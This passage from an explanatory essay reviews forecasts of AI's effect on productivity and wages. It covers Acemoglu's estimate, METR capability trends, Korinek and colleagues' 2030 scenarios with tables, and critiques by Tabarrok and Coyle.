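Each input was debatable even then. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not of language models. The 27% is the average of two experiments with early tools, which saved about 14% in customer support and 40% in professional writing. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs. Their median estimate was ten times as high, at 0.68 points a year. The formula would give 7.5% over ten years if AI could help with half of all tasks, firms used it for half of those, and it cut total costs by 30%.

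AI has improved much faster than the inputs to Acemoglu's forecast allow for. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Acemoglu's list of tasks that AI can do and his estimate of the saving on each are therefore out of date. Yet the productivity figures have so far been closer to his forecast than to the high ones, because the share of work that people do with AI is still small. His forecast could still prove far too low by 2034 if firms start using what the models can already do.

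### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out three possible paths for the American economy to 2030. They work for the AI developer Anthropic and used its Claude models as a research and writing assistant. Some of their figures on current use come from records of what people do with Claude. Anthropic gains if investors and governments expect AI to matter a great deal, so the assumptions are worth checking, though the paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and one of them is close to Acemoglu's forecast. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions.

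The productivity gain is roughly labour's 60% share of income, times the share of tasks that people or firms do with AI, times the gain on each of those tasks, measured in logarithms. The table applies this formula to the paper's estimates for mid-2026, and the other rows give the paper's own results for 2030.

| | Tasks within AI's reach | Share of those done with AI | All tasks done with AI | Extra output per task | Total factor productivity | GDP compared with no AI |
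|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | 35–57% | +0.3–0.4% | |
| Modest, 2030 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 35% | +0.7% | +1.6% |
| Substantial, 2030 | 30% | 40% | 12% | 57% | +3.1% | +8.3% |
| Extreme, 2030 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 123% | +13.4% | +32.4% |

In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of tasks, close to Acemoglu's 4.6%, and productivity rises by almost as much as in his estimate, but by 2030 instead of 2034. GDP rises by more than productivity in every scenario because firms also add machinery. In a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026, the median answers were close to the substantial scenario, although about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time.

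In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is about 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15.4% a year. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%, but because the economy is larger, workers' total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Owners of capital receive the whole gain, and their income is 81% higher than without AI.

The total is stable, but the effects differ widely between workers. Wages in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. Unemployment is 11.9% overall and 17.9% among cognitive workers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the income lost in cognitive occupations and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

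Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes the unchanged total as proof that labour's share can fall without labour income falling. Tabarrok uses the paper's code to extend the scenarios to ten years and finds that workers as a group would need compensation only in the modest scenario. Tabarrok also thinks the adjustment would be easier than it looks, since a retiring accountant does not have to retrain as a nurse if a young person chooses nursing over accounting.

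The unchanged total depends on how quickly firms can add machinery. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows by 3% for each 1% rise in what it earns. They also report GDP and the labour share for other values, and multiplying the two gives labour income in each case.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its earnings | GDP compared with no AI | Labour share | Total labour income compared with no AI |
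|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | 41% | −17% |
| 3% (their choice) | +32% | 45% | About the same |
| 6% | +37% | 47% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43% | 49% | +17% |

When the supply of chips, memory and power stations is hard to expand, owners of existing machines face less competition from new ones, so they keep more of the gain and workers get less. Computer prices were rising in late 2026, which makes the upper rows more plausible for the next few years than in the long run.

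Korinek and colleagues also describe large-scale so-so automation. AI spreads as in the substantial scenario, but it mostly replaces people, creates no new tasks for them and runs on machinery that is hard to expand. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, and total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Restoring the income of cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain in GDP.

The model leaves out several things that could change these results. It doesn't include rapid improvement in robots or the value people get from using AI at home. It also omits some of the feedback between research and automation, which is partly why research by AI raises output by well under 1% by 2030 in the model. Finally, it assumes that lost wages never reduce spending, so it cannot produce a demand collapse like the one on the automated island.

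### What the output is for

Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy in December 2026, objects to this approach. The scenarios, like most economic studies of AI, estimate how much more an economy could produce, but few such studies ask what people would want the extra output for. She argues that growth comes from meeting human needs, and that a problem stops driving growth once someone has solved it.

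Coyle gives the example of a fifteenth-century monk who takes about two years to copy a manuscript. Europe then made perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year, but within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press it was printing millions of books a year. Printing changed Europe profoundly, but later growth came from other things, though the monk might well have predicted that printing would drive the economy from then on. Much like Imas, Coyle expects value to move to relationships, trust and perhaps handmade things as AI's share of the economy shrinks.

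The objection is valid, because all work in the scenarios goes into a single final product that people always want more of. The model therefore cannot show people having enough legal documents or software, as they eventually had enough light. In the extreme scenario, the number of people in cognitive jobs falls by more than a fifth, and many of those who leave move to jobs such as building, cooking and caring. Whether GDP rises by 32% depends partly on whether people want that many more houses, meals and hours of care.

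Coyle's history is weaker evidence about the next few years. Printing and electricity became small parts of the economy only after people had plenty of both, and spending on light grew faster than incomes for decades before that. AI is still at the stage where spending on it rises as its price falls, and the scenarios stop in 2030. Coyle compares the scenarios' growth rates with growth in the late 1990s, when broadband internet added about one percentage point a year to American growth. Growth in the substantial scenario, 5.4% in 2030, would be slightly faster than in that boom, and growth in the extreme scenario would match China's as it grew out of poverty.
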